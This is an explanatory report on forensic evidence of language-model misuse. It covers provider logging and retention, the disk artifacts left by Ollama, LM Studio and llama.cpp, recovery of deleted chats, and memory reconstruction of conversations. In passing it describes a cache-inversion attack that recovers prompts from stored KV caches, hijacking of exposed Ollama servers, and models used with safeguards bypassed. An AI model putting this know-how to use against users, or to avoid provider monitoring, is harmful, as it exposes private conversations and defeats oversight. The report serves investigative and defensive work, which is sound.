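# Forensic traces of AI misuse on self-hosted models, and whether they can replace provider monitoring

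## What does an AI provider see, and what is lost when a model runs elsewhere?

Digital forensics is the recovery and interpretation of evidence from computers, phones and networks. When someone uses a large language model (a program that generates text) to write fraudulent messages or malicious software, the evidence depends heavily on where the model ran. Most people use a model through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. The company behind the service runs the model on its own machines and records who asked for what, and those records make up its provider-side visibility. Other models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters, called weights, for anyone with suitable hardware to download and run. A self-hosted model runs outside its developer's service, on hardware that the user controls, rents or has taken over, so the developer cannot see how it is used.

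### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a person asks a hosted chatbot to draft an email in the style of a bank. Under the May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. When the person connects, it also receives the IP address, browser type, time of the request and device identifiers, and it estimates a general location from the IP address. It also receives the prompt and any uploaded files, which it may monitor for misuse. If the user later deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, but it may keep material longer if it has banned the content or the account.

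Software developers reach the same models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and different terms apply there. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. The logs may include prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, which are automated systems that score text for signs of misuse. These scores are also records, and a provider may keep them for years longer than the conversations they describe. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged consumer chats for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

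Storing all this can help companies detect serious misuse, which can spread over many sessions and accounts, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains. A system that examines each exchange alone and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, under the rules in its *Covered Models*.

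The hosted record also has gaps. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing. Anthropic offers eligible customers a temporary version of this even for the publicly available models on its covered list. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a newer design that leaves the content in storage the customer controls, or encrypts it with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, so an investigator would have to ask the customer for the text. As an exception, OpenAI keeps for manual review any images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

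Investigators obtain a provider's records through legal process. In the United States, OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order or equivalent for account data, and a search warrant or equivalent for prompts and outputs. While an agency seeks the order or warrant, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days on a valid request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. If the first request arrives after a 30-day log has expired, there may be nothing left to preserve. Courts occasionally override a provider's deletion schedule. In 2025, in a lawsuit with The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats and ordinary API data that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover zero-retention API traffic.

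Police do use this route. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for account data and disclosed data in 146 of them. It also received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in 62. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account data and 146 for content in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported 20 requests for account data and two for content in late 2025. These counts don't separate cases of model misuse from cases where a chat happened to be relevant to some other crime. OpenAI also wants enough information to identify the account unambiguously, which a detective who holds only the finished email does not have.

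### The parts of a self-hosted model

If the same person downloads a model and asks it for the same email, several programs do the work that the company did. Each can leave artifacts, which are files, log entries or memory contents that can serve as evidence.

The weights are stored in a large file on disk, often in GGUF, a common format that also holds the model's vocabulary and descriptive data. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so an examiner can learn from the file which model was available, but not what anyone asked it. An inference engine, such as llama.cpp, loads the file and computes the output. It works on tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The engine also keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token already processed in a session. It holds them in the KV cache, and the model uses them to relate new text to earlier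 text.

Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues point out in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* that the tokens and the cache can be interpreted only with the model that produced them. The model file is therefore both an artifact itself and necessary for interpreting others. Tokens and cache are volatile evidence, which disappears when a program ends or a machine loses power. The weights and any saved chats remain on disk until someone deletes or overwrites them.

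An inference server, such as Ollama or vLLM, usually wraps the engine. It accepts requests from other programs or machines and returns the model's answers. The user types into a client, typically a chat window much like ChatGPT's. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025), a forensic study of such programs, separates "backend runtime" applications, which download and run models, from client interfaces. It adds a third class, integrated platforms, which combine the two and so leave both kinds of artifact in one place. Some users add an agent framework, software that lets the model call tools, run commands and use the results to choose its next step. An agent's records can therefore cover actions as well as conversation.

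### Who keeps the conversation

The model server is usually stateless, meaning it does not carry the conversation over from one message to the next. A chat request to Ollama must include the chat history as a list of messages, so the client has to keep that history and resend it each time. Hosted model APIs commonly work the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request.

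The first place to look for a conversation is the client, which may be on a different machine from the model. Each request also includes the earlier exchanges, so if an investigator finds a single late request in a log or memory image, they can recover most of the conversation from it.

According to the same documentation, a developer may write the earlier replies in a submitted history by hand, so they need not have come from the model. A stored history is therefore good evidence of what the client sent, but weaker evidence that the model wrote every reply attributed to it.

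Not every interface is stateless. The chat interface described in LM Studio's *Stateful Chats* stores conversations by default and needs only an identifier to continue one. Anthropic is testing message threads that briefly keep a conversation on its servers, and OpenAI's Responses API normally stores responses for 30 days. An investigator has to establish which program and interface were in use before drawing conclusions from a server that holds no conversations.

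### What vanishes and what moves

The table sets the two routes side by side. It assumes default settings on the hosted side.

| Record | Hosted service | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Held by the provider | No account with the model's maker; a download site, software company or hardware rental firm may hold one |
| Network address | In the provider's logs | None for a model used on the same machine; otherwise possibly with the server or a network operator |
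| Prompt and output | Held by the provider for a period, and often by the client | On the user's side, chiefly in the client |
| Safety flag | Held by the provider, sometimes for years | Vanishes, unless whoever runs the model adds a classifier |
| Model file | On the provider's machines only | On the disk of whichever machine runs the model |
| Preservation for legal process | The provider can freeze the account's data on request | No provider to ask; investigators need the machine itself, or a third party's records |

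The safety flag is the only entry that disappears entirely, and without it the model's maker has no chance of noticing the misuse while it is happening. Most of the other entries are held by someone else, in some cases by companies that know fairly little. Ollama states that it does not see prompts that users run locally, and under its *Privacy Policy* (2026) it collects basic account information and limited usage metadata, but not the content of prompts or responses. Such records might help to show that a person used the software, but would not show what they used it for.

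### Five deployments

"Self-hosted" covers arrangements that leave evidence with very different people. The simplest is an offline personal computer, where the client, engine and weights are all on one machine. Once the model is downloaded, no outside party can see the conversation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the device becomes the only meaningful source of evidence. Investigators then depend on seizing it, preferably while the program is still running.

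The user may instead run an inference server on their own machine, at home or in an office, and connect to it from a laptop or phone. That device then probably holds the conversation, while the server holds the weights and perhaps a log of requests. If the connection crosses the internet, a network operator may have a record that the two machines were in contact, though not necessarily of what they sent each other.

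When someone runs a model on a rented graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs large models quickly), the rental firm would ordinarily have a customer account, a payment and the times of use. These are some of the records an AI provider would have had, but the rental firm has no particular reason to look at prompts. When the rental ends, the disk and memory return to the firm, and the next customer's work may overwrite the data on them.

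People can also misuse a model on somebody else's server. Ollama by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but owners can change that, and many have left their servers exposed, meaning that anyone on the internet can use them without a password. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts reachable from the internet over 293 days of scanning. Fewer were open at any one time, since 36% appeared in the scans only once and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. The scans measured exposure, not abuse, so the number of hijacked servers is unknown. When a server is hijacked, the intruder gets the output and the owner pays for the electricity. The model file and any server logs are on the owner's machine, while the conversation history is on the intruder's, which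 could be anywhere. Even the owner can be hard to find, because *Silent Brothers* could not classify the type of network for between 16% and 19% of the results, depending on the method.

In the last arrangement, the client runs on the user's computer but the model runs on a provider's servers. Many desktop clients can work this way if the user enters an API key, a secret code that ties each request to an account. Jeong and colleagues warn that examining the user's online account will generally miss these conversations, because the client stores the history and the service doesn't add it to the chats visible in a browser. They are right about the chat history, but the provider is still worth contacting. OpenAI's default abuse logs cover API use for up to 30 days, and the key found in the client points to the account that police would need to name in a request.

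Ollama complicates this further because it offers both local and cloud-hosted models, and says it does not store or log the content of cloud requests. Investigators who find Ollama on a disk cannot tell from that alone where the model ran, and if it ran on a company's servers, the company may not have kept the text.

### Four levels of attribution

Attribution means linking an act to its source, which can mean identifying at least four different things: the tool (the client, server or agent framework), the model whose weights produced the output, the machine that ran the model or sent the requests, or the person responsible. Each requires its own evidence. A hosted account helps identify the person because it links a prompt to a name, a payment and a network address. However, the account holder may not be the person responsible. Anthropic, for example, reports misuse through stolen customer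 credentials.

A made-up case shows how far apart the last two levels can be. Police seize a server that has been sending fraudulent bank emails. A script on it shows that the text came from an Ollama server, and the saved requests include the model's name and an internet address. The internet company's subscriber records lead police to a family's home computer, which has the model file on its disk. They have now identified the tool, the model and the machine that generated the emails. But the family had left Ollama open to the internet, the computer kept no record of who connected, and the sending server was rented under a false name. Nothing on either machine identifies the person who wrote the script.

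## What do local model programs leave on disk?

The family's computer in that example held little more than a model file, because the prompts came from somebody else's script. A person who chats with a model on their own machine usually leaves far more on the disk, though the amount depends on the program. Two studies have measured this by creating conversations and then looking for them.

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux. Murtuza used clean virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one), copied each disk bit by bit before and after installing a program and its models, and compared the copies to see what the program had added. To test recovery, Murtuza then ran the same ten prompts in each of the six combinations of program and operating system, shut the machine down normally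 and searched the disk. The prompts ranged from a question about baking a cake to requests for code, and included unique keywords to make the searches easier.

Jeong and colleagues tested more programs, but only on Windows 11. The six local applications were Ollama, LM Studio, Chatbox, Msty, Jan and GPT4All. They performed each action, such as downloading a model or sending a message, at least 50 times per application, in varying order, and watched which files changed. They then deleted some of the resulting data through each application's interface and checked what was left.

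### Ollama

Ollama stores each model in parts (the weights, a prompt template, a licence and some settings) and writes a manifest, a small file that lists the size and SHA-256 hash of each part. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one byte produces a different code. Ollama also uses the hashes as file names. An examiner can recompute a part's hash, compare it with the manifest and look for the same value in a public model library. A match is very strong evidence that this exact model was on the disk.

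The presence of a model on disk does not prove that anyone ran it. Binalyze's *AI Models*, which documents a forensic tool for listing local models, includes the same caution.

When a user removes a model, Ollama deletes the manifest and any parts that no other model needs. The server log still has a record of the download, and Jeong and colleagues used it to recover the names, times and manifest details of all five models they had deleted. Murtuza lists this log inside the hidden `.ollama` folder that holds the models. According to Ollama's documentation, the log on Windows is in a separate application data folder, so someone who copied only `.ollama` would miss it.

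Ollama also keeps a plain text history of what the user typed into its text interface. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts from this file on both operating systems, but none of the answers, because Ollama does not write them there. Prompts sent from other programs were also missing. Murtuza still gives the file five out of five for forensic value, while Jeong and colleagues consider it of limited use because most people reach Ollama through another program. Jeong and colleagues are right about misuse by script, like the bank emails, since the history would be empty.

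An examiner should also check Ollama's settings, which can show that the owner moved the models to another drive or that the server accepted connections from other machines. On the family's computer, a server open to other machines would have supported their account that an outsider could have used the model.

### LM Studio

LM Studio, a desktop application with its own chat window, leaves a much fuller record. It saves each chat as a separate file in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, with the prompts, the answers, the times, and the model's name and settings. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and their answers on both operating systems. The file's name gives the time LM Studio created the chat, in milliseconds since the start of 1970.

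In its documentation, LM Studio confirms where the files are but advises against relying on their structure. The company can change the format at any time, so a tool that reads one version correctly may misread the next.

Jeong and colleagues found a separate record of downloads, `download-jobs-info.json`, that lists each model's name, size, SHA-256 hash and download address. The entry remains after the user deletes the model. If the publisher has not taken the file down, an investigator can download it again from that address and check that the hash matches. If the model is still on the disk, the folders containing it are normally named after the publisher and the repository, even if the user has renamed the file.

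LM Studio also keeps copies of documents that the user attaches to a chat. It stores a small file beside each copy with the document's original name, size and hash. If a company suspects that an employee fed a confidential report to a model, it can hash its own copy of the report and look for the same value. A match would show that the identical file went into LM Studio. For longer documents, the program extracts the text and saves it in a cache so that the model can search it. Murtuza notes that this text may remain after the user has deleted the original.

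Saved presets can help show intent. A preset may include a system prompt, which gives the model instructions for a whole conversation. A prompt to write every message as a bank's fraud department would be hard to explain as idle curiosity. LM Studio also keeps unfinished drafts of presets. It may also store access tokens for outside services such as Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and a token can lead investigators to an account and possibly a name.

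Murtuza describes an LM Studio folder of "API prediction history" that reportedly captures every request the program processes, including those that never appear in the chat window. It would therefore include requests from scripts, which Ollama's command history misses. A single file in the folder can exceed 500 megabytes, and the files are in a binary format, so an examiner would need a way to decode them. The ten-prompt test covered only the chat files, so there is no recovery rate for this folder. The folder is also missing from the list of LM Studio artifacts that Jeong and colleagues compiled from an earlier version.

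### llama.cpp

llama.cpp, the engine inside many of these applications, can also run on its own from a terminal. In the version that Murtuza tested it had no standard installation folder, and the most useful record came from the shell, the program that accepts typed commands. Shells commonly keep a history. A command that starts llama.cpp names the model file and the settings, and sometimes includes the prompt itself. Murtuza recovered such commands on both operating systems.

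The user can instead start llama.cpp in interactive mode and type prompts into the running program. The shell never receives those prompts, and Murtuza recovered none of them from disk. An investigator's best chance of finding them is to capture the computer's memory or search the part of the disk where the operating system temporarily stores memory contents when memory runs low.

Debian's *Bug#1141599* (2026), a report to the developers of the Debian version of Linux, describes a user who could not find a command in llama.cpp for saving a conversation. The user also tried sending the program's output to a file, but neither the prompts nor the replies reached it. The source code in Debian's *cli.cpp* is consistent with this report, since it keeps the list of messages in a variable in the program's memory. A follow-up notice, Debian's *Processed* (2026), marks the problem as fixed in the original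 llama.cpp project, so newer builds can probably save a transcript, but presumably only for users who ask for one.

llama.cpp also has a web interface, which works differently. According to documentation that Debian distributes with the source code, it stores conversations in IndexedDB, a database inside the user's web browser. An examiner who finds llama.cpp on a machine should therefore search the browser's files too, on whichever device the user connected from.

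Models have also become easier to find because llama.cpp now stores those it downloads from Hugging Face in that site's standard cache folder. Mintlify's *obtaining models* gives the folder names, which combine the names of the publisher and the repository. Inside, as Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains, each file has a name derived from its contents, much like the parts of an Ollama model.

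### Identifying a renamed model

A GGUF model file begins with the letters "GGUF" whatever its name or location, so a search of the whole disk for that marker will find it even if a user has renamed it `holiday.mov` and moved it into a folder of videos. Murtuza recommends this search for models outside the usual folders.

The next part of the file gives the model's architecture (its general design, such as Llama or Qwen), number of parameters, full vocabulary and the amount of text it can handle at once. It also gives the quantization level, which is how much the precision of the weights was reduced to make the file smaller. Free software can read all this without running the model.

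These descriptive details probably can't fingerprint a model precisely on their own, although Murtuza writes that they can. Developers often retrain an existing model for a new purpose, and the result can have the same architecture, size and vocabulary as the original. In that case, the examiner can use the details to narrow the search to a family of models, and the hash of the complete file to identify the particular one. If `holiday.mov` has the same hash as a file on Hugging Face, or as an entry in LM Studio's download record, the examiner knows which model it is.

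If someone changes a single word of the description, the file's hash no longer matches any public hash, even though the model behaves exactly as before. The examiner then has to go back to the descriptive data or compare the weights with those of likely candidate models.

Identifying the model can also help rule it out. A model that only produces text cannot have made an image, and a model the user downloaded in March cannot have generated an email sent that January. It is much harder to show that this model, and not a similar one elsewhere, generated a particular message.

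### What remains after deletion

Someone who has misused a model may well delete the conversation. Jeong and colleagues tested whether deleted items could be recovered. They downloaded ten models in each application that allowed downloads, then deleted five. They also created 100 chats, 100 file uploads and 100 generated files in each application that supported them, and deleted half. They then searched for the deleted items with LangurTrace, their open-source tool. The table shows how many it recovered. A dash means that the study reports no result.

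| Application | Model downloads | Chats | Uploaded files | Generated files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 5 of 5 | – | – | – |
| Chatbox | – | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| LM Studio | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | – |
| Msty | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | – |
| Jan | 5 of 5 | 50 of 50 | – | – |
| GPT4All | 0 of 5 | 0 of 50 | – | – |

The column for model downloads counts evidence that the user had downloaded a model. It does not mean that LangurTrace brought back the weights.

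After a user deleted something, nearly always either all of the information remained on disk or none of it did, depending on whether the application had also written it somewhere else. Jan kept a detailed log that repeated the conversations, the model downloads and even the user's API keys in readable text. Deleting a chat did not change the log, so it still contained all 50 deleted chats. Msty removed the messages but left the uploaded files in their own folder. GPT4All stores each chat in a single file that includes the full contents of any uploaded document, so deleting the chat also deletes those contents.

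Jeong and colleagues recovered 29 of the 50 deleted chats from Chatbox, the only application with a partial result. Chatbox keeps its chats in a configuration file and occasionally makes backup copies, which it later deletes. A deleted chat was recoverable only if a surviving backup contained it.

The result for LM Studio seems to conflict with Murtuza, who describes its deleted chats as "highly recoverable from unallocated space", meaning disk space marked as free. Deleting a file usually marks its space as free without immediately erasing the contents, so an examiner can search that space for recognisable fragments, which is called carving. LM Studio's chats should be good candidates for carving because they are plain text with predictable labels.

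However, the two studies looked in different places. Jeong and colleagues searched existing files and found no other copy of the chats. They did not try carving or check the older snapshots that Windows sometimes keeps, so they acknowledge that some unrecovered items might still be retrievable. Murtuza had carving software and included deletions in the test script, but does not report how many deleted chats were recovered. The claim of high recoverability appears in the description of the file format, not in the experimental results.

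Both studies could be right, because an LM Studio chat can disappear from the file system and still exist as fragments in free space until new data overwrites them. Many solid-state drives clear freed space by themselves, so the fragments may not last long. Neither study reports a recovery rate for carving, so an investigator should try it but not rely on it. The same applies to deleted messages in Msty, which uses SQLite, a database format in which deleted records can remain until the program reuses their space.

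Murtuza also points out that LM Studio can leave folders behind when a user deletes a model. Such a folder suggests, at best, that the model was once there, and an investigator can't recover chats from it.

### Newer versions

These findings apply to particular versions, and all three programs have changed considerably since. Jeong and colleagues tested Ollama 0.6.5 and LM Studio 0.3.14, both from spring 2025. Murtuza installed Ollama 0.11.8, LM Studio 0.3.24 and build 6316 of llama.cpp in August 2025. The LM Studio version in Murtuza's study is not entirely clear, because the study lists 0.3.24 next to installation files named 0.2.22.

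By 21 November 2026, Ollama had reached version 0.40.17, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). It now has a graphical chat app, described in Windows Central's *Ollama Launches User-Friendly GUI App for Effortless Local AI on Windows 11*. TRACE, a forensic collection tool from 2026, gathers a conversation database along with other Ollama files. Neither study mentions such a database. If it holds full chats, the finding that Ollama saves prompts but not answers no longer applies to people who use the app. It would still apply to people who use the text interface, unless Ollama has changed that too.

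On 4 September 2025, LM Studio added an option to move deleted chats to the operating system's trash instead of removing them at once (LM Studio, 2025). With this option on, a chat that the user believes is gone may still be intact there. Both studies tested earlier versions. LM Studio has also made some remnants less likely by fixing a bug that left empty folders behind after users deleted models (LM Studio, 2026). These folders are probably the leftovers that Murtuza noticed.

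LM Studio's maker also has a newer application, Bionic, which it describes as a separate app organised into projects and sessions. A session can use a model on the same computer, on another of the user's devices or in the company's cloud, where the company promises not to retain the data. Bionic can run alongside LM Studio and use it to run local models, so a conversation in one application might involve a model that the other loaded. The latest entry in LM Studio's *Changelog* (2026) is version 1.2.3, from 25 November. Neither forensic study covers Bionic.

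llama.cpp changes fastest of all. ggml-org's *llama.cpp b7348* replaced the command-line program that Murtuza had tested with a new one and moved the old one to a different name. In November 2026, Ollama was already using build 12257, nearly 6,000 builds after the one in the study. An examiner should therefore record the exact version on the seized machine, install the same version on a clean one, and repeat a few known actions to see what it writes. Both studies worked this way in the first place, and it takes far less time for one program than for six.

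### Building a timeline

Investigators can learn more by putting several records in order, including the files that model programs write and the operating system's traces of which programs ran.

On Windows, one such trace is Prefetch, a set of small files that help programs start faster. Each file records a program's name and the times of its most recent launches, up to eight on current versions of Windows. Another trace, Shimcache, lists program files that Windows has checked for compatibility. It is weaker evidence because a program can appear there without having run. On Linux, the shell history may contain the command that started the program. Bash, the most common Linux shell, doesn't save times by default, so its history may show the order of commands but not when they ran.

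In a made-up case, police seize a Windows laptop after a victim receives a fraudulent bank email. The laptop has LM Studio on it, along with a chat file named `1764979200000.json`. The number in the filename counts milliseconds since the start of 1970 and converts to midnight UTC on 6 December 2025. The examiner combines this date with the other records.

| Time (UTC) | Record | What it indicates |
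|---|---|---|
| 5 December, 21:40 | LM Studio's download record | Someone downloaded a particular model, with a known web address and hash |
| 5 December, 23:57 | Windows Prefetch | LM Studio started |
| 6 December, 00:00 | Name of the chat file | LM Studio created a new chat |
| 6 December, 00:04 | Message inside the chat file | A prompt asked for an email in the bank's style, and the model wrote one |
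| 6 December, 00:31 | Victim's mail server | An email with the same wording arrived |

The examiner first has to convert all the times to the same time zone. Midnight UTC on 6 December was 7 p.m. on 5 December in New York and 9 a.m. on 6 December in Seoul. If one tool shows local time and another shows UTC, the chat may appear to begin hours before LM Studio started.

The hash in the download record connects the first row to the model on the disk, and the wording of the email connects the chat to the victim. The chat file alone would be less convincing, because anyone with access to the laptop could edit or rename it. To fake the whole sequence, they would have to change several files in different formats and keep them consistent.

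The first four times in the table all come from the laptop's clock, so if that clock was wrong, all four are wrong. The only independent time comes from the victim's mail server. It places the email after the chat, as expected, but the order would be the same if the laptop's clock had been ten minutes slow. None of the records shows who was using the laptop, which is a separate problem when such evidence reaches court.

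### Collecting the files

Gathering all these files by hand is slow because there are many programs and their versions differ. LangurTrace automates the work for the six applications in the study by Jeong and colleagues. It copies the relevant files with KAPE, an established forensic program, then extracts the conversations and settings into readable reports. In the deletion test, it correctly read everything that the researchers had not deleted.

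TRACE, from the developer IONSEC, has a wider range. Its documentation lists 26 collectors, each for a different program or type of evidence, including the three programs discussed here, several coding assistants and browser-based AI services. TRACE calculates a SHA-256 hash for every file it copies and records the file's original location and the time of collection. Investigators can recompute the hashes later to check whether a file has changed since it was collected. TRACE can also merge the records into a single timeline and assign a risk score from 0 to 100. The score may help an investigator decide which computers to examine first, but it is not evidence of an offence, because a safety researcher's conversations could easily contain the same suspicious patterns.

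The documentation for TRACE gives no recovery rates like those for LangurTrace, so an examiner should test it on known data. The documentation also lists LM Studio's conversations as a LevelDB database, while both studies and the company describe JSON files. TRACE may collect from a different store, or the documentation may be wrong, so the examiner should check that the JSON files were collected.

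TRACE also deliberately leaves out the model weights, which can take up many gigabytes and which people can't usefully read. This is sensible for a quick search across a company's computers, but in a criminal case the examiner should copy the weights separately, since they may be needed to identify a renamed model or interpret what remains in the computer's memory.

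## What can be recovered from memory after a chat is deleted?

After an application deletes a chat from the disk, the text may still be in the computer's memory, where a running program keeps its working data. Programs rarely erase memory when they release it, so the old contents stay there until the program or the operating system overwrites them. If no other copy of the chat remains on disk, memory may be the only source.

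### Why copies remain

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, put a random identifier in each prompt they sent to llama.cpp's server, then searched the server's memory for it after the model had answered. They found 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt. The server makes one copy when it unpacks the request, another when it inserts the prompt into the model's chat template (fixed wording that marks whose turn it is), and more whenever a growing piece of text needs a larger block of memory. It then releases the old copies without clearing them.

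Later requests did not reliably overwrite earlier ones. After 12 simulated users took turns using the same server, the researchers could still recover prompts from 11 of them.

The researchers also modified llama.cpp to overwrite some of this data. The number of copies fell from 110 to 78, but prompts from 11 of the 12 users were still in memory. Clearing the KV cache changed the response time by less than 0.6%. Developers have good privacy reasons to clear memory more thoroughly, so a future version could leave much less for investigators to recover.

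Deleting a chat in the client may not affect these copies, because a stateless server receives no notice of the deletion. If the client is on a laptop and the server is elsewhere in the house, the server's memory may be the better place to look.

### The size of the KV cache

The inference engine also holds the conversation in two forms that people can't read directly: a list of token numbers, and the KV cache. The cache is far larger. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer stores a key and a value for every token, usually in several parallel sets called KV heads. The head dimension is how many numbers make up each key or value. The size in bytes is therefore:

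2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

For a model with 32 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers, one token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. The first 2 is there because the engine stores both keys and values. A conversation of 4,096 tokens takes up 512 MiB.

The token numbers for the same conversation take up only 16 KiB, at 4 bytes each. They are also more useful, because the model's vocabulary converts them directly back into text.

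### How ORISA recovers a deleted chat

Xu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a tool called ORISA that recovers both the tokens and the KV cache from Android apps. They started with Iris, an app that stores no chats on disk. Its KV cache grew from 7.71 to 19.48 megabytes over five turns of conversation. When they deleted the chat, the app discarded its pointer to the cache's location in memory but left the contents intact.

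ORISA needs a copy of the app's memory and a copy of its files. It works in five phases:

1. It searches the files for GGUF models and compares their architecture, dimensions and quantization with the details in memory, to find the model that the chat used.
2. It looks for the token numbers. If the pointer to them is gone, it searches for long runs of numbers that all fall within the model's vocabulary and have valid positions attached. It then converts them into text and separates the user's prompts from the model's replies.
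3. It finds the KV cache by its size and header, and checks the position of each entry against the recovered tokens.
4. It renumbers the entries and enlarges the context window, the amount of text the model can use at once. The engine will then also use entries that the original session had dropped.
5. It packs everything into a saved session and loads it into llama.cpp on another computer, with the same model. An investigator can then put new questions to the revived session.

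Retrained models can share these descriptive details, so ORISA might pick the wrong file in phase 1 if the phone has two versions of the same model. The recovered text would probably still be correct, since both versions would normally share a vocabulary, but the revived session could answer differently from the original.

Xu and colleagues tested ten apps, each with three models (Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) and context windows of 256 and 512 tokens, for a total of 60 configurations. They fed invented project notes into each session until it exceeded 1,024 tokens, deleted the chat in the app and copied the app's memory. ORISA recovered all the tokens and cache data that had been inside the window. The amounts match the formula. For the small Llama model, which has 16 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 64, the formula gives 16,384 numbers per token and about 4.19 million for 256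 tokens, as the study reports.

ORISA also recovered some of the older text that no longer fit in the context window, averaging 38.02% of the tokens and 32.60% of the cache data. The paper's abstract gives 32.60% and 38.59% instead, but according to its results table, the first is the average for cache data and the second is the cache figure for one app, PocketPal.

The average also combines very different results for the two window sizes. ORISA recovered between 16% and 24% of the older tokens with a 256-token window, and between 37% and 74% with a 512-token window. Counting tokens both inside and outside the window, it recovered about 617 of the 1,056 tokens in an average session, or 58%. Both windows were very small. A conversation of this length would fit easily in a 2,048-token window, so the full recovery inside the window is probably the more relevant result for short chats.

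The researchers also adapted ORISA from llama.cpp to another engine, mllm, by adding details of how mllm arranges its data. They then recovered 493 tokens from a session with a 256-token window.

### The program must still be running

ORISA works only if the app is still running when investigators seize the phone. It can't be used if the user has closed the app, the phone has restarted, or Android has shut the app down to free memory. Android is more likely to shut down large apps, and a local model makes an app very large.

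Investigators also need access to another program's memory, which Android normally blocks. The researchers had already given themselves full control of the Google Pixel 6 they used. They argue that police can get the same access with commercial tools or unpatched security flaws, but they didn't test this on a locked phone.

The study also doesn't report how recovery declines with time. The researchers copied the memory after deleting the chat, and they don't mention waiting or starting a new conversation first. They note that the old data remains until new conversations overwrite it, so the results are best read as showing what can be recovered soon after deletion.

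### Recovered words and new answers

ORISA produces two kinds of material that investigators need to keep separate. The recovered tokens are text that the engine processed before the seizure. The answers from the revived session are new text that a model generated afterwards in response to an investigator.

Recovered text can include words the user did not write. In one app, ChatterUI, ORISA found instructions that the app had added to a chat character's description. An investigator could mistake these instructions for something the suspect had typed.

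Xu and colleagues go further, saying that investigators can treat the revived session's answers as "credible evidence". To test this, they gave 20 project notes to each of 30 sessions, then asked the original session and its revived copy the same 15 questions. Ten questions were about notes in the chat, and five were about things that nobody had mentioned. They instructed the model to answer only from earlier messages and to give a fixed reply if the information was missing. The results below are for the revived sessions.

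| Subject of the question | Asked | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note in the chat | 300 | 291 | 9 |
| Something never mentioned | 150 | 124 | 26 |

The original sessions had exactly the same totals, so ORISA evidently copied them well. The ORISA paper concludes that the answers show what the model would have said if the chat had continued. This seems right, but an investigator usually wants to know what the suspect said, and the original model was also wrong about that in 35 cases. When asked for a client's passphrase that nobody had mentioned, Llama 3.2 in the Iris app replied "DEBUG-ON-2025", and an investigator could not tell from the answer alone that it was false.

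The problem gets worse when investigators ask questions at random. If they ask 100 questions and the chat contains the answers to only ten, they should expect about ten correct answers and 16 invented ones at the error rates in the table. Larger models might produce fewer invented answers, since all three in the study were small enough to run on a phone, but the error rate would have to be much lower before investigators could put much trust in a single answer without other evidence.

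Leading questions add another risk. In the paper's example, a suspect has obtained bomb-making instructions from a model with its safeguards bypassed, and the investigator asks the revived session to repeat them. The model can write such instructions again, and the new version may contain steps the suspect never saw. Xu and colleagues warn that an investigator's prompts can influence later answers, and suggest returning to the recovered state from before the questioning.

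A model continuing a restored chat may also leave out a plan that the chat contained. Ibrahim and colleagues restored 200 saved llama.cpp sessions that each contained a secret, then asked the model to continue the conversation. Every session was restored successfully, but the secret appeared in only 126 of the continuations. Gemma and Qwen models repeated it in all 50 of their trials, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus did so in one of 50.

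It is also unclear how much the questioning adds. Xu and colleagues report that revived sessions retained 169.6% of the original knowledge, but they compare against the notes that still fitted in the original small window rather than all the notes supplied. On average, the researchers supplied 94 notes, 27 were still in the window, and the revived session listed 46, about half of the total.

Under the published algorithm, ORISA keeps an older cache entry only if it matches a recovered token. The investigator should therefore already have the text behind nearly everything the revived session can draw on, and reading that text avoids the risk of invented answers. Questioning the session might still help find passages to check in a very long conversation.

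### Rebuilding the text from the cache

The cache may survive when the token list does not. An investigator could load the cache into a model and prompt the model to repeat the conversation. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more accurate method, designed as an attack on cloud services that store their caches unencrypted.

The method recovers the text one token at a time. Starting at the beginning, the researchers ran candidate tokens through their own copy of the model and compared each resulting cache entry with the captured one. The correct token produced a much closer match than the others, so they added it to the text and moved on to the next position. To save time, they tried the model's most probable next tokens first.

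They tested this on 1,000 samples of real chatbot conversations and scored the recovered wording with ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect match. With the exact model and calibration on known text, the scores were at least 0.977, even with the cache from a single layer. Without calibration, they ranged from 0.36 to 0.84. An examiner who has the model file can run known text through it, so calibration should be possible.

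Asking the model to repeat the conversation gave an average score of only 0.42. The repeated version often preserved the general meaning, but it would be an unreliable source for exact quotes.

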